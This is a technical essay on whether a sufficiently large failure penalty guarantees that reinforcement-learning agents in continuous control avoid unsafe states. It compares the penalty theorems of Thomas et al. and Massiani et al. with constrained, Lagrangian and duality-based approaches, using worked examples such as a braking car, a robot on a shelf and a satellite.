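# Whether a large enough safety penalty can guarantee that a trained agent avoids unsafe states in continuous control

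## The question, and what a guarantee of safety could mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical reward chosen by its designers. To discourage accidents, designers often subtract a large number from the reward whenever one occurs. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) observed that most people set the size of this penalty by rule of thumb, and proved that, under certain conditions, a finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe. How far a robot's designer can rely on this theorem depends on how "optimal" and "safe" are defined in it.

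### A car and a pedestrian

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates the problem with a car that has to brake before it reaches a pedestrian. Suppose the road is straight, the pedestrian stands still, and the agent picks a new acceleration ten times a second. The *state* is what the agent needs to know to predict what comes next, here the distance to the pedestrian, d, and the car's speed, v. The *action* is the acceleration, anywhere from −8 m/s² (full braking) to 3 m/s². A transition rule, which may involve chance, gives the next state. The states, actions, transition rule, reward and a discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

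A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. Let the reward for each step be the number of metres the car covers. The *return* is then the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The *discount time* τ expresses the same thing as a duration, through γ = e^(−1/τ). With γ = 0.99 it comes to about 100 steps, or ten seconds for this car.

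The *value function* V(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s. A companion function, Q(s, a), is the return from taking action a first and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the transitions involve no chance, and s′ is the state that follows, then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′), and V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

An *optimal policy* always picks an action with the highest Q. Many learning algorithms estimate Q from experience until the two sides of this equation match.

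The set-up so far does not discourage collisions. If the pedestrian never moves and a collision ends the run, the optimal policy drives into the pedestrian, because the car covers the same distance as it would by stopping just short, but in less time.

### States that have not failed yet

The *failure set* contains the states that the designer declares unsafe, here d = 0. To stay out of it, the car must brake early. At 16 m/s it needs two seconds and 16 metres to stop, so it can still stop from 20 metres away. From 10 metres, even under full braking, it reaches the pedestrian after about 0.8 seconds, still moving at almost 10 m/s. The car at 10 metres has hit nobody, but every course of action ends in a collision, so it is in an *unrecoverable state* ("irrecoverable" in the paper by Thomas and colleagues, "unviable" in the one by Massiani and colleagues).

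The *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever. For this car, it contains the states where d is greater than v²/16. A policy counts as safe if it avoids failure from every state in the kernel, so it doesn't have to save the car at 10 metres, which is outside the kernel.

A designer can specify the failure set without knowing any mechanics, but the kernel depends on them. If rain halves the braking power, the stopping distance doubles to 32 metres and the car at 20 metres drops out of the kernel, while the failure set stays the same. Thomas and colleagues therefore ask the designer to specify only the failure set. They assume that failure follows within some fixed number of steps once the agent is in an unrecoverable state. The longest possible delay is the *time to failure*, T_f. For the car, T_f is at most the time needed to brake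 to a standstill, which is two seconds from 16 m/s.

### Why tables give way to neural networks

Control is continuous when states and actions are real numbers, such as the angles of a robot's joints and the torques its motors apply, even if time advances in steps. In a small problem with finitely many states and actions, a program can keep a table with one Q for every state-action pair. If the problem is also deterministic, Thomas and colleagues call safety "essentially trivial", because one can work backwards from the failure set and rule out every action that leads into it.

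Tables quickly become too large to be practical for robots. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, which has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions even with only three settings per joint. Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a standard simulated robot, takes 17 real-valued actions and returns 348 real-valued observations. Three settings per action would give about 129 million combinations, and a table would also require dividing each observation into discrete values.

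A neural network replaces the table with a function whose adjustable weights produce an estimate for any state, including states the agent has never visited. Lillicrap and colleagues trained two networks together, a critic that estimates Q and an actor that outputs an action. Training shifts the actor's weights towards actions that the critic rates more highly. The method solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks, but, as they acknowledged, using networks of this kind meant losing the mathematical guarantee that learning converges.

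### Two ways to charge for a failure

Papers on safety penalties use two conventions, and the same penalty value means very different things in each. Massiani and colleagues subtract a *failure penalty* p once, when the agent enters the failure set, and then move the agent to a sink state where it earns nothing more. With discount factor γ, the penalty for a failure at step T lowers the return by γᵀp. The *discounted risk* ρ is the expected value of γᵀ, counted as zero on runs without a failure. In the *penalised problem*, the agent maximises its expected return minus pρ, with no other safety condition.

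Thomas and colleagues instead keep the failed agent where it is and charge it C at every step for ever. From step T onwards this adds up to

γᵀC + γᵀ⁺¹C + γᵀ⁺²C + … = γᵀ · C/(1 − γ),

so a running charge of C is worth a one-off penalty of p = C/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a charge of 1 per step equals a single penalty of 100. With γ = 0.999 it equals 1,000. Anyone who compares a "penalty of 100" across two papers has to find out first whether it means p = 100 or, at γ = 0.99, p = 10,000.

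The two often look alike in code. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues ends the episode at failure and sets the failed state's value to −C/(1 − γ) instead of simulating the endless penalties. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train one component of their system with a reward of 1 for each safe step and a single penalty of 1/(1 − γ) at failure, which is equivalent to C = 1. Its values range from −1/(1 − γ), for failure on the next step, to +1/(1 − γ), for never failing. The converted value of p can differ by at most one step's reward, because Massiani and colleagues let the agent keep its ordinary reward for the step on which it fails and Thomas and colleagues do not.

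### Four kinds of guarantee

Engineers who promise that a policy is safe may mean any of the following. F is the failure set, δ is a permitted probability, c is a cost that the designer assigns to undesirable states or actions, and d₀ is a limit on the total cost.

| Guarantee | Condition on the policy |
|---|---|
| No failure on any trajectory | The state stays outside F at every step, whatever disturbance occurs |
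| Failure with probability zero | P(the state ever enters F) = 0 |
| Failure below a stated probability | P(the state enters F within the horizon) ≤ δ |
| Expected cost below a limit | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d₀ |

The first two nearly coincide, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) treats them as identical. They differ over infinite time, since a coin that lands heads forever is possible but has probability zero. The first also requires knowing which disturbances can occur, while the second requires knowing their probabilities. The first can easily be impossible to meet. If the pedestrian may walk into a stationary car, and the car cannot reverse, then contact is possible from every state under every policy, so the viability kernel is empty. Engineers often respond by weakening the requirement to "legal or passive safety", as *Provably Safe Reinforcement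 Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes, so that an unavoidable collision caused by someone else no longer counts against the agent.

A probability of safety means little unless its time horizon is stated. Brunke and colleagues write their probabilistic condition for each time step separately. A car that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step, independently, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 steps. The joint condition in the table covers the whole run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists it among seven common formulations.

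Limits on expected cost are among the most popular formulations and the easiest to misread, because policies with the same expected cost can have very different probabilities of failure. For example, suppose failure means driving on the wrong side of the road, with a cost of 1 for each step spent there and no discounting. A policy that strays for one step on every drive has an expected cost of 1, and so does a policy that strays for 100 steps on one drive in a hundred. A limit on expected cost can still bound the probability of failure. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever failing cannot exceed the expected number of steps in failure, so a limit of 0.01 on that number keeps the probability at or below 0.01. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise find that a suitable cost can imply a limit on failure probability,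 but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

Discounting removes even that one-way protection. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to crash at step 500 has a discounted risk of about 0.007, so it would satisfy a limit of 0.01. A limit of exactly zero avoids this problem, because ρ is zero only if the probability of failure is zero.

The definition of the viability kernel changes with the guarantee too. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the kernel contains the states from which a policy can avoid failure regardless of an adversary's disturbances. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, require avoidance with probability one. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the states where the infimum of the failure probability over all policies is zero. This condition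 is slightly weaker, since policies might bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero without any of them reaching it. Eisele and colleagues require avoidance only with probability 1 − δ over a finite horizon, because they allow unbounded noise and so cannot guarantee anything over an infinite one.

Brunke and colleagues rank safety in three levels: guaranteed, satisfied with a stated probability, and merely encouraged. They put penalties in the lowest level, together with limits on expected cost. The theorems on sufficient penalties are interesting partly because they show that penalties can provide a guarantee of the highest level.

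### Which policy, and at what time

Safety after training is separate from safety during training. However large the penalty, an agent without a model of its surroundings typically has to crash a few times before it learns to avoid crashing. Those crashes matter much more on hardware than in a simulator. Massiani and colleagues confine their results to the optimal controller and leave safe learning to others, whereas Eisele and colleagues aim to reduce failures during training. Mestres and colleagues want a bound on constraint violation after every policy update. However, they trained the policies for their humanoid robot and drone in simulation before transferring them to hardware, and they acknowledge that the experiments do not meet all the assumptions of their theory.

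The trained policy is seldom optimal. Its *optimality gap* ε is the amount by which its penalised return falls short of the best possible, and theorems about optimal policies cover only ε = 0. Krasowski and colleagues point out that even a correctly defined reward does not guarantee a safe trained policy, for instance because agents cope badly with states unlike those in training. The proof by Massiani and colleagues requires the values of unrecoverable states to fall without changing the values inside the viability kernel. A neural network computes both with the same weights, so lowering the value of a car at 15 metres may also lower the value of a car at 17 metres, which can still stop. Massiani and colleagues called it "an important open question" whether a finite penalty still ensures safety for such controllers.

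Researchers take three positions on the larger question. Some hold that a large enough penalty suffices. Others want to make safety a constraint, separate from the reward. A third group wants to enforce or certify safety outside the reward, for example with a filter that checks each action at run time. They disagree on four questions: whether a sufficient penalty exists when states vary continuously, how randomness in the system or the policy changes the guarantee, whether training comes close enough to the optimal policy, and how trained agents behave when designers raise the penalty.

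## The view that a large enough penalty suffices

The reward an agent can gain by failing is limited, because each reward has an upper limit and an agent in an unrecoverable state has limited time to collect rewards before it fails. If the penalty is large enough that even the best return from failing is lower than the worst return from staying safe, then failing is never the better choice while the agent can still avoid it. Two theorems give a sufficient penalty that a designer can, in principle, calculate. Thomas and colleagues proved one for a penalty that continues after failure, and Massiani and colleagues proved a more general one for a one-off penalty.

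### The lemma for a running charge

An action is *safe* if it leads to a state in the viability kernel, and *unsafe* if it leads to failure or to an unrecoverable state. Thomas and colleagues assume that transitions are deterministic, that every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that failure follows within H* steps of any unsafe action, whatever the agent does afterwards. H* counts steps from the unsafe action, while the time to failure T_f counts them from the unrecoverable state, so H* is one step longer.

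Their lemma concerns C, the amount that a failed agent pays at every step for ever. If

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max,

then in every state, every safe action has a higher Q than every unsafe one.

To prove it, take a state in which the agent has both kinds of action. After the unsafe one, the best it can hope for is to fail as late as possible, at step H*, and to earn r_max on every step until then. From step H* onwards it pays C. Its return is therefore at most

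r_max(1 + γ + … + γ^(H*−1)) − C(γ^H* + γ^(H*+1) + …) = [r_max − (r_max + C)γ^H*]/(1 − γ).

After the safe action, the agent is in a state from which some policy avoids failure for ever. Even if that policy earns only r_min on every step, the return is

r_min(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_min/(1 − γ).

The safe action is certain to be better if the first amount is smaller than the second, that is, if

r_max − (r_max + C)γ^H* < r_min.

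Solving for C gives the condition in the lemma.

An optimal policy that starts in the kernel has at least one safe action available, and with this C it prefers that action to every unsafe one. The next state is then also in the kernel, where the same reasoning applies, so the policy never fails. The proof doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, so the lemma covers continuous control as long as H* exists. H* doesn't exist in some models of robots, because an agent can put off an unavoidable failure for arbitrarily long.

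### How large the charge has to be

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The table gives the value that C must exceed, and the equivalent one-off penalty C/(1 − γ), for each of two discount factors.

| H* | C, γ = 0.99 | One-off penalty, γ = 0.99 | C, γ = 0.999 | One-off penalty, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 | 0.0101 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 | 0.105 | 105 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 | 0.649 | 649 |

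Without discounting, a one-off penalty just above H* would be enough, because an agent that earns at most 1 per step can collect at most H* before it fails. The rest of each figure comes from discounting, which shrinks the penalty more than the rewards that come before it. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away counts for only 0.66% of its nominal size. Each additional discount time of delay, about 100 steps here, multiplies the necessary penalty by roughly e. When failures are slow to arrive, a designer can therefore greatly reduce the necessary penalty by raising γ. For H* = 500, moving from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999 cuts it by a factor of more than 20.

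The penalty required for the car approaching a pedestrian is modest. If the car's top speed is 16 m/s, its reward is at most 1.6 metres per step. Once it can no longer stop in time, it hits the pedestrian within two seconds, or 20 steps. With H* = 21 and γ = 0.99, the lemma requires C to be above about 0.38, which is equivalent to a one-off penalty of about 38 metres.

That penalty is much larger than necessary. If the car drives on at full speed instead of braking at the last moment, it covers the final 16 metres in one second rather than two. Because of discounting, covering them sooner is worth about 0.25 metres, so a penalty of one metre would outweigh the gain. The lemma's figure is much higher because it compares the best conceivable unsafe run, 21 steps at top speed, with the worst conceivable safe run, in which the car never moves again.

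To use the lemma, a designer needs only γ, the smallest and largest rewards, and H*. Thomas and colleagues' training algorithm recalculates C after every episode from the range of rewards observed so far. H* is unknown, so they substitute the number of steps their learned model predicts ahead, usually 10.

### Values inside and outside the kernel

Massiani and colleagues replace the crude limits in this argument with the values of actual states. For a state in the kernel, let V be the highest return that any safe policy can get. For any state, let V_p be the highest penalised return that any policy can get, safe or not. In continuous time, where rewards accumulate at some rate per unit of time, their condition for safety is

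largest V_p outside the kernel < smallest V inside the kernel.

They call this the *zeroth-order condition*, because it compares the values themselves and not their slopes. (Strictly, "largest" and "smallest" mean the supremum and infimum.) In discrete time, each side also includes the reward for the step that decides the matter:

R_out + γ · (largest V_p outside) < R_in + γ · (smallest V inside),

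where R_out is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel and R_in the lowest reward for a step that stays inside.

Suppose the condition holds and some policy leaves the kernel at time T. The proof uses a second policy that copies the first until just before T and then switches to a safe one. Both policies earn the same until the switch. After that, the first can earn at most the largest value outside the kernel, while the second can earn at least the smallest value inside it. The first policy therefore cannot be optimal.

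It remains to show that a penalty can bring the condition about. From an unrecoverable state the agent fails within T_f, so a penalty p lowers its return by at least p·e^(−T_f/τ). If R is the highest reward rate available in unrecoverable states, then

V_p outside ≤ Rτ(1 − e^(−T_f/τ)) − p·e^(−T_f/τ).

The right-hand side falls without limit as p grows, whereas V inside the kernel does not depend on p at all. Writing V_min for the smallest V inside and requiring the right-hand side to be lower gives the threshold

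p* = (Rτ − V_min)·e^(T_f/τ) − Rτ.

For every p above p*, all optimal policies of the penalised problem are safe. They are also optimal for the constrained problem, so the penalty reduces task performance no more than the safety constraint does.

The lemma of Thomas and colleagues is a special case with less information. Substituting r_max for R and the worst conceivable value, r_min·τ, for V_min turns the formula into

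p* = τ[(r_max − r_min)·e^(T_f/τ) − r_max],

which is their bound with τ in place of 1/(1 − γ). The same substitutions in the discrete-time formula give exactly C/(1 − γ) + r_max. The additional r_max is the reward that Massiani and colleagues let the agent keep on the step on which it fails.

Discounting reduces the penalty for a late crash, but it reduces whatever the agent gains from that crash by the same factor. The ratio of gain to penalty when the agent would leave the kernel is therefore the same as it would have been at the start. The penalty is still larger, so postponing a crash does not make it optimal.

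### Why larger penalties do no harm in theory

A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same at p = 300 as at p = 3 million, while the return of any policy that risks failure falls as p rises. Once p is large enough to make the best safe policy optimal, that policy remains optimal at any larger p, and V_p equals V throughout the kernel. A designer who cannot calculate p* can therefore choose a penalty far larger than necessary and still get the right optimal policy.

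Massiani and colleagues describe the constrained problem as an unconstrained one confined to the kernel, with only the safe actions available. A large enough penalty has the same effect as removing the unsafe actions, and the designer does not have to know which actions those are.

Many penalties in numerical optimisation do not enforce a constraint exactly at any finite weight. Consider maximising x subject to x ≤ 1. If the penalty is k times the square of any excess over 1, the best choice is x = 1 + 1/(2k), which breaks the limit for every finite k because the gain from a small enough excess is larger than the penalty. If the penalty is k times the excess itself, the best choice is exactly x = 1 for any k above 1. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a method for reinforcement learning under constraints, states that smooth penalties such as squares typically need an infinite weight, while certain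 nonsmooth ones can be exact at a finite weight under additional conditions.

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues restate the earlier theorem in these terms and call the discounted risk an exact penalty function. It is exact because the time to failure is bounded. While x can exceed 1 by a small amount, an agent that enters an unrecoverable state has a discounted risk from there of at least e^(−T_f/τ). A large enough p makes the resulting loss as large as the designer likes.

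### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the formula with a robot that drives along a shelf of length L at speed v. If it drives off the edge, it falls for time T_f and breaks when it hits the ground. The shelf is the viability kernel, the air below is the set of unrecoverable states, and the ground is the failure set.

The reward is deliberately bad. The robot earns −1 per unit of time on the shelf, 0 once it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while it falls. Take τ = 1, L = 1 and v = 0.2, so that the robot needs five units of time to cross the shelf. From the ledge, driving to the far end has a return of −(1 − e^(−5)), or about −0.993. Falling for one unit of time earns 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632, minus 0.368p for the penalty. At p = 4 the fall is worth about −0.84, and the robot jumps. At p = 5 it is worth about −1.21, and the robot stays on the shelf. The exact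 threshold in this example is

p* = τ(2 − e^(−L/(vτ)))·e^(T_f/τ) − τ,

which comes to about 4.4. In general the theorem only guarantees that p* is high enough, but here it is also the lowest penalty that works.

When the penalty is slightly too low, the robot's safety depends on where it starts. At p = 4, it drives off the ledge only if it starts within about 0.32 of the edge. From anywhere else on the shelf, the far end is close enough to be the better choice. A designer who tested only from the middle of the shelf would conclude that a penalty of 4 was sufficient, but the theorem requires safety from every state in the kernel.

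The threshold p* is very sensitive to how long the fall lasts. If the fall takes five units of time instead of one, p* rises from 4.4 to about 295. Nearly all of the increase comes from the longer delay before the penalty, which discounting reduces to 0.7% of its full size as measured from the moment the robot leaves the ledge. The reward for falling also grows, but only from 0.632 to 0.993.

Increasing the discount time τ has two opposing effects on the required penalty, p*. With T_f = 1, a short-sighted robot with τ = 0.2 needs a penalty of about 59, because the crash is five discount times away. At τ = 10 the delay hardly matters, yet p* is about 5.4, higher than at τ = 1. This is because a far-sighted robot at the ledge gives full weight to the long, unrewarding drive to the other end, which it can avoid by falling. As τ increases further, p* approaches 6, the sum of the five units of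 negative reward the robot avoids and the one unit of reward it earns while falling. If staying safe can be unpleasant, making an agent more far-sighted therefore lowers the required penalty only up to a point.

### Charging earlier

One remedy for slow failures is to apply the penalty sooner. If the designer could penalise the robot the moment it leaves the shelf, T_f would be zero and a penalty of about 1 would suffice, even if the fall lasted five units of time. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend that, where one unrecoverable state leads to another, designers penalise the earlier one.

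This requires some knowledge of where the kernel ends, which for the car means estimating its stopping distance. Overestimating that distance would also penalise states from which the car could still stop, and the optimal policy might then keep the car further away than necessary.

*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) uses a neural network, the *safety critic*, to estimate the discounted probability that the current policy will fail. The algorithm reduces each positive reward in proportion to this estimate, multiplied by a weight λ, and still applies the penalty C at failure. An agent heading for a crash therefore receives less and less reward before it fails. Honari and colleagues prove that safe actions have higher values than unsafe ones if λ satisfies a certain inequality and C satisfies the bound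 of Thomas and colleagues. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that failure arrives within H* steps. In the experiments, they set H* to 10 for all seven simulated tasks, although these ranged from running robots to a robotic hand that holds an egg. The reward also depends on the critic, and the critic on the policy, so the agent's objective changes during training, which does not happen with a fixed penalty.

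### How the task reward moves the threshold

The formula for p* depends on the task reward through R, the most that an agent can earn on its way to failure, and V_min, the lowest return that a safe agent can expect. A higher R or a lower V_min increases the necessary penalty.

Adding the same constant to every reward also changes the penalty required, because an agent stops collecting ordinary rewards once it fails. In a task that never ends, the constant would raise every policy's return equally and so would not affect which policy is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, the one-off penalty has to exceed 10.6. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, it has to exceed 110.6, because a safe agent could now lose 1 on every step forever, a discounted total of −100. If 1 is added instead, the threshold is negative and no penalty is needed. Many simulated robot tasks include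 such an addition, called an "alive bonus". Thomas and colleagues removed it from their tasks so that the ordinary reward would not already encode the safety objective.

Massiani and colleagues show the effect of less uniform changes in a simple model of a satellite. Its state consists of its distance from the planet and its radial speed. Gravity pulls it inwards and its orbital motion pushes it outwards, and the two balance at a distance of 10. A weak thruster can push it either way. The satellite fails if its distance falls to 1, where it crashes, or reaches 15, where it loses radio contact. They divided the states into a grid of 401 by 301 points and calculated the value function by brute force. They used a discount factor of 0.6, which makes the agent very short-sighted, since a penalty ten steps away counts for only 0.6% of its full size.

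In the first version, the satellite receives a reward of 1 for resting at the balance point and 0 otherwise. It cannot reach that point from an unrecoverable state, so before the penalty every state outside the kernel has a value of zero. No state inside the kernel has a negative value, so any positive penalty makes the optimal policy safe. The penalty is unnecessary in this model because the satellite can reach the balance point from anywhere in the kernel and would forfeit the reward by crashing.

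The general argument applies whenever the designer rewards only success and success lies inside the kernel. A penalty is still useful in states where the agent can survive but cannot succeed. Without a penalty, crashing and surviving both have zero value there, so an optimal policy might do either. Any penalty for crashing, however small, makes surviving the better choice.

Designers seldom use such sparse rewards, because an agent that explores at random may take a very long time to find the goal. They usually add rewards for things that tend to go along with success. In the second version, the satellite earns 1 whenever its distance is between 9 and 11, regardless of its speed. A satellite that rushes through this band on its way to a crash therefore collects the same reward as one that is settling into position. With p = 1, some unrecoverable states still have higher values than some states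 in the kernel. Making the value function safe required p = 111.

The third version discourages high speeds and the use of the thruster. At each step, the reward drops by 1 if the satellite's radial speed is 2 or more, and also drops by the square of the thrust. The difficulty here arises inside the kernel, where a fast-moving satellite can still avoid a crash but loses reward as it recovers, whereas crashing ends these losses. This reward requires a penalty of 136, even though it contains no bonus for anything dangerous.

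Adding positive reward inside the kernel or negative reward outside it never raises the threshold. Massiani and colleagues call such additions benign. A designer who roughly knows the kernel can use this to decide where to put extra reward. For the satellite, that might mean rewarding the right distance only when the speed is also low.

*MonoRace* (2026), which describes a racing drone that won against champion-level competition, rewards progress towards the next gate and subtracts a fixed penalty for a collision. *SkyDreamer* (2025) also rewards progress, but its drone trains without a crash penalty. Its developers found that such penalties hindered learning and brought no benefit over ending the episode, which already deprives the drone of all future rewards. This is consistent with the formula, in which p* is zero or negative whenever every drone in the kernel can still earn at least as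 much reward as any doomed drone could collect before it crashes. The car does need a penalty, because it has nothing more to earn once it has stopped in front of the pedestrian.

With a reward of zero everywhere, the designer can also identify the kernel from the value function, because any positive penalty makes the value exactly zero inside the kernel and negative outside. For the satellite with p = 1, however, discounting leaves a gap of only about 0.005 between the values inside and outside, which a larger penalty widens. With the reward that discourages speed, Massiani and colleagues could still separate the two sides, but only with a cut-off between −4.54 and −4.53, which would be hard to guess in advance.

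### What the theorems prove, and why designers like them

Both theorems describe exact optimal policies in deterministic systems with a bounded time to failure. Thomas and colleagues extend theirs to a learned model of the system, and *ROSARL* (2023) proposes a threshold for random transitions, the "Minmax penalty". The penalized problem is also exactly equivalent to the constrained one only when the designer permits no risk. Massiani and colleagues show that penalties alone are a poor way to find the best policy with, say, a 1% discounted risk of failure.

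Within those limits, a large enough penalty gives the designer both a safe policy and the best possible task performance, without a description of the kernel, a model of the system or a separate safety mechanism. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the quantities in the formula are often hard to obtain and that the minimum penalty is often impossible to compute. But a designer who can set an upper bound on the time to failure, from experience with falling robots or braking cars, can also set one on p*.

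A penalty is attractive in practice because it leaves the designer with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The designer needs only to detect failures and add one term to the reward, and can then use any standard algorithm. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) trains legged robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids, with PPO and SAC, two of the most widely used algorithms. Its reward includes "a large negative constant" whenever an episode ends in failure.

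Switching algorithms can still change a penalty's effect. In *Bridging the Gap*, the SAC runs use γ = 0.97 and the PPO runs use γ = 0.99, both at 50 steps per second. If a robot falls one second after it can no longer recover its balance, discounting reduces the penalty to about 61% of its full size under PPO and 22% under SAC. SAC also rewards the agent for varying its actions at random. Massiani and colleagues prove that with this kind of reward, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly, although a large enough one can come arbitrarily close.

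Massiani and colleagues support the practice by citing a 2019 benchmark by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in which penalty methods found policies that satisfied the constraints and outperformed algorithms designed for constrained problems. But those methods adjusted the penalty during training rather than fixing it in advance. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because a very large one can make the agent explore poorly and the numerical problem harder to solve.

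## The view that safety should be a constraint and not part of the reward

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, whose benchmark Massiani and colleagues cite, argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that safety requirements belong in constraints, separate from the reward for the task. They wanted designers to choose a limit on unsafe behaviour and leave the size of the penalty to the algorithm.

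### Setting a limit instead of a price

They argue first that a designer can set a limit on accidents before training without the information needed to choose a penalty. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose reckless driving brings in one extra trip per hour, worth 10, and causes one extra collision every 50 hours. Reckless driving is then more profitable unless the fine is above 500. To work out that figure before training, the designer would have to know how many extra trips and collisions result from reckless driving, and the figure would change if fares rose. The designer could set a limit of one collision per 1,000 hours without knowing any of this, and would not have to change it when fares changed.

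Ray and colleagues argue that a designer cannot work out before training which fixed penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too low, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. They also object that even a penalty that makes the final policy safe does not limit accidents during training. Safety requirements, they add, usually have a point beyond which reducing unsafe behaviour further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A constraint can be set at that point, whereas a penalty keeps trading away reward to reduce unsafe behaviour beyond it. They conjecture that constraints also transfer better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies to a robot whatever it is building.

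The formal version is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which adds one or more costs to the ordinary kind, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the designer wants the policy π that maximises the expected return J(π) subject to

J_c(π) ≤ d₀,

where J_c is the expected total cost. In Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that move through cluttered spaces, each step on which the robot does something unsafe costs 1 by default. A common limit is 25 per episode. Where episodes last 1,000 steps, an agent that satisfies this constraint may still spend 2.5% of its time, on average, doing something unsafe.

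Using a constraint still requires someone to write a cost function. *ROSARL* objects that this can be as hard as designing a reward, which leaves the designer with two functions to get right instead of one. Ray and colleagues accept that a badly designed cost function can produce an unsafe agent, but argue that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. For collisions and falls, the objection gives little reason to prefer a fixed penalty over a constraint, because both need the same failure detector.

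### A penalty that adjusts itself

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the Lagrangian method as often the most practical way to train constrained policies. It introduces a *multiplier* λ, which is never negative, and combines return and cost in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ[J_c(π) − d₀].

While λ stays fixed, λd₀ is a constant, so maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. The algorithm trains the policy on that reward, measures the average cost, and then updates the multiplier:

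new λ = max(0, λ + β[J_c(π) − d₀]),

where β is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 25, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.01. If the agent averages a cost of 40, λ rises to 0.65 and unsafe steps become more expensive. If it averages 10, λ falls to 0.35. The algorithm repeats these steps until the cost settles near the limit.

If the cost is discounted and equals 1 when the agent enters the failure set and 0 otherwise, then J_c is the discounted risk ρ and λ is the failure penalty p. The Lagrangian method therefore searches for the right failure penalty based on how often the agent fails.

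This search tends to overshoot. The multiplier λ adds up past excesses, so it keeps rising until the cost falls back to the limit. It is then at its highest, so the agent becomes too cautious, λ falls, and the violations start again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) recognised this as the behaviour of integral control, and damped the swings by making λ also respond to the current excess and its rate of change. Recalculating the best λ for each new policy would make the swings worse because, as *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, that value is zero whenever the cost is below the limit and the highest permitted value whenever it is above.

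The basic method does not provide the safety during training that Ray and colleagues asked for, because λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. It also relies on estimates of future cost. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a Lagrangian agent whose cost estimate fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100. Training favoured actions with low estimates, and the estimates had no lower bound until the developers set one at zero.

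### What strong duality leaves open

For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches. A policy that respects the limit has an L at least as high as its return, so D(λ) is never below the best return in the constrained problem. *Strong duality* means that D(λ*) equals that best return for some multiplier λ*. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) proved strong duality for bounded rewards in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, under *Slater's condition*, which requires some policy to keep the cost strictly below the limit.

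The result holds because policies can be mixed. If an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its expected return and expected cost are the averages of theirs. The attainable pairs of cost and return therefore form a convex region, and a straight line of slope λ* touches its edge at the constrained optimum. A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly, which leaves a duality gap. Paternain and colleagues show that this gap is at most proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ, which multiplies the error by 100 when γ = 0.99.

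Strong duality partly supports using a penalty, because it implies that for some fixed penalty weight, the constrained optimum is among the policies that maximize the penalized reward. However, other policies that maximize it may be unsafe. Paternain and colleagues conclude that penalty weights and constraint limits describe the same set of trade-offs, but they prefer limits because they are often much easier to specify.

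Massiani and colleagues show this with two states, one safe and one failed. The agent starts in the safe state. It can stay there for a reward of 0, or leave for a reward of 1 and fail on the next step. The discount factor is 0.1 and the designer permits a discounted risk of 0.01. To keep the sums short, let the agent choose only once, leaving with probability θ. Its expected return is θ and its discounted risk is 0.1θ, so the best permitted policy leaves exactly 10% of the time. With a failure penalty p, the agent instead maximises

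θ − p · 0.1θ = θ(1 − 0.1p).

(Massiani and colleagues also multiply this by γ, which does not affect the comparison.) The best policy always leaves if p is below 10 and never leaves if p is above 10. At exactly 10, every policy scores zero, including the one that always fails. Strong duality holds with λ* = 10, and the policy that leaves 10% of the time is one of the maximisers at that penalty, but no penalty makes it the only one.

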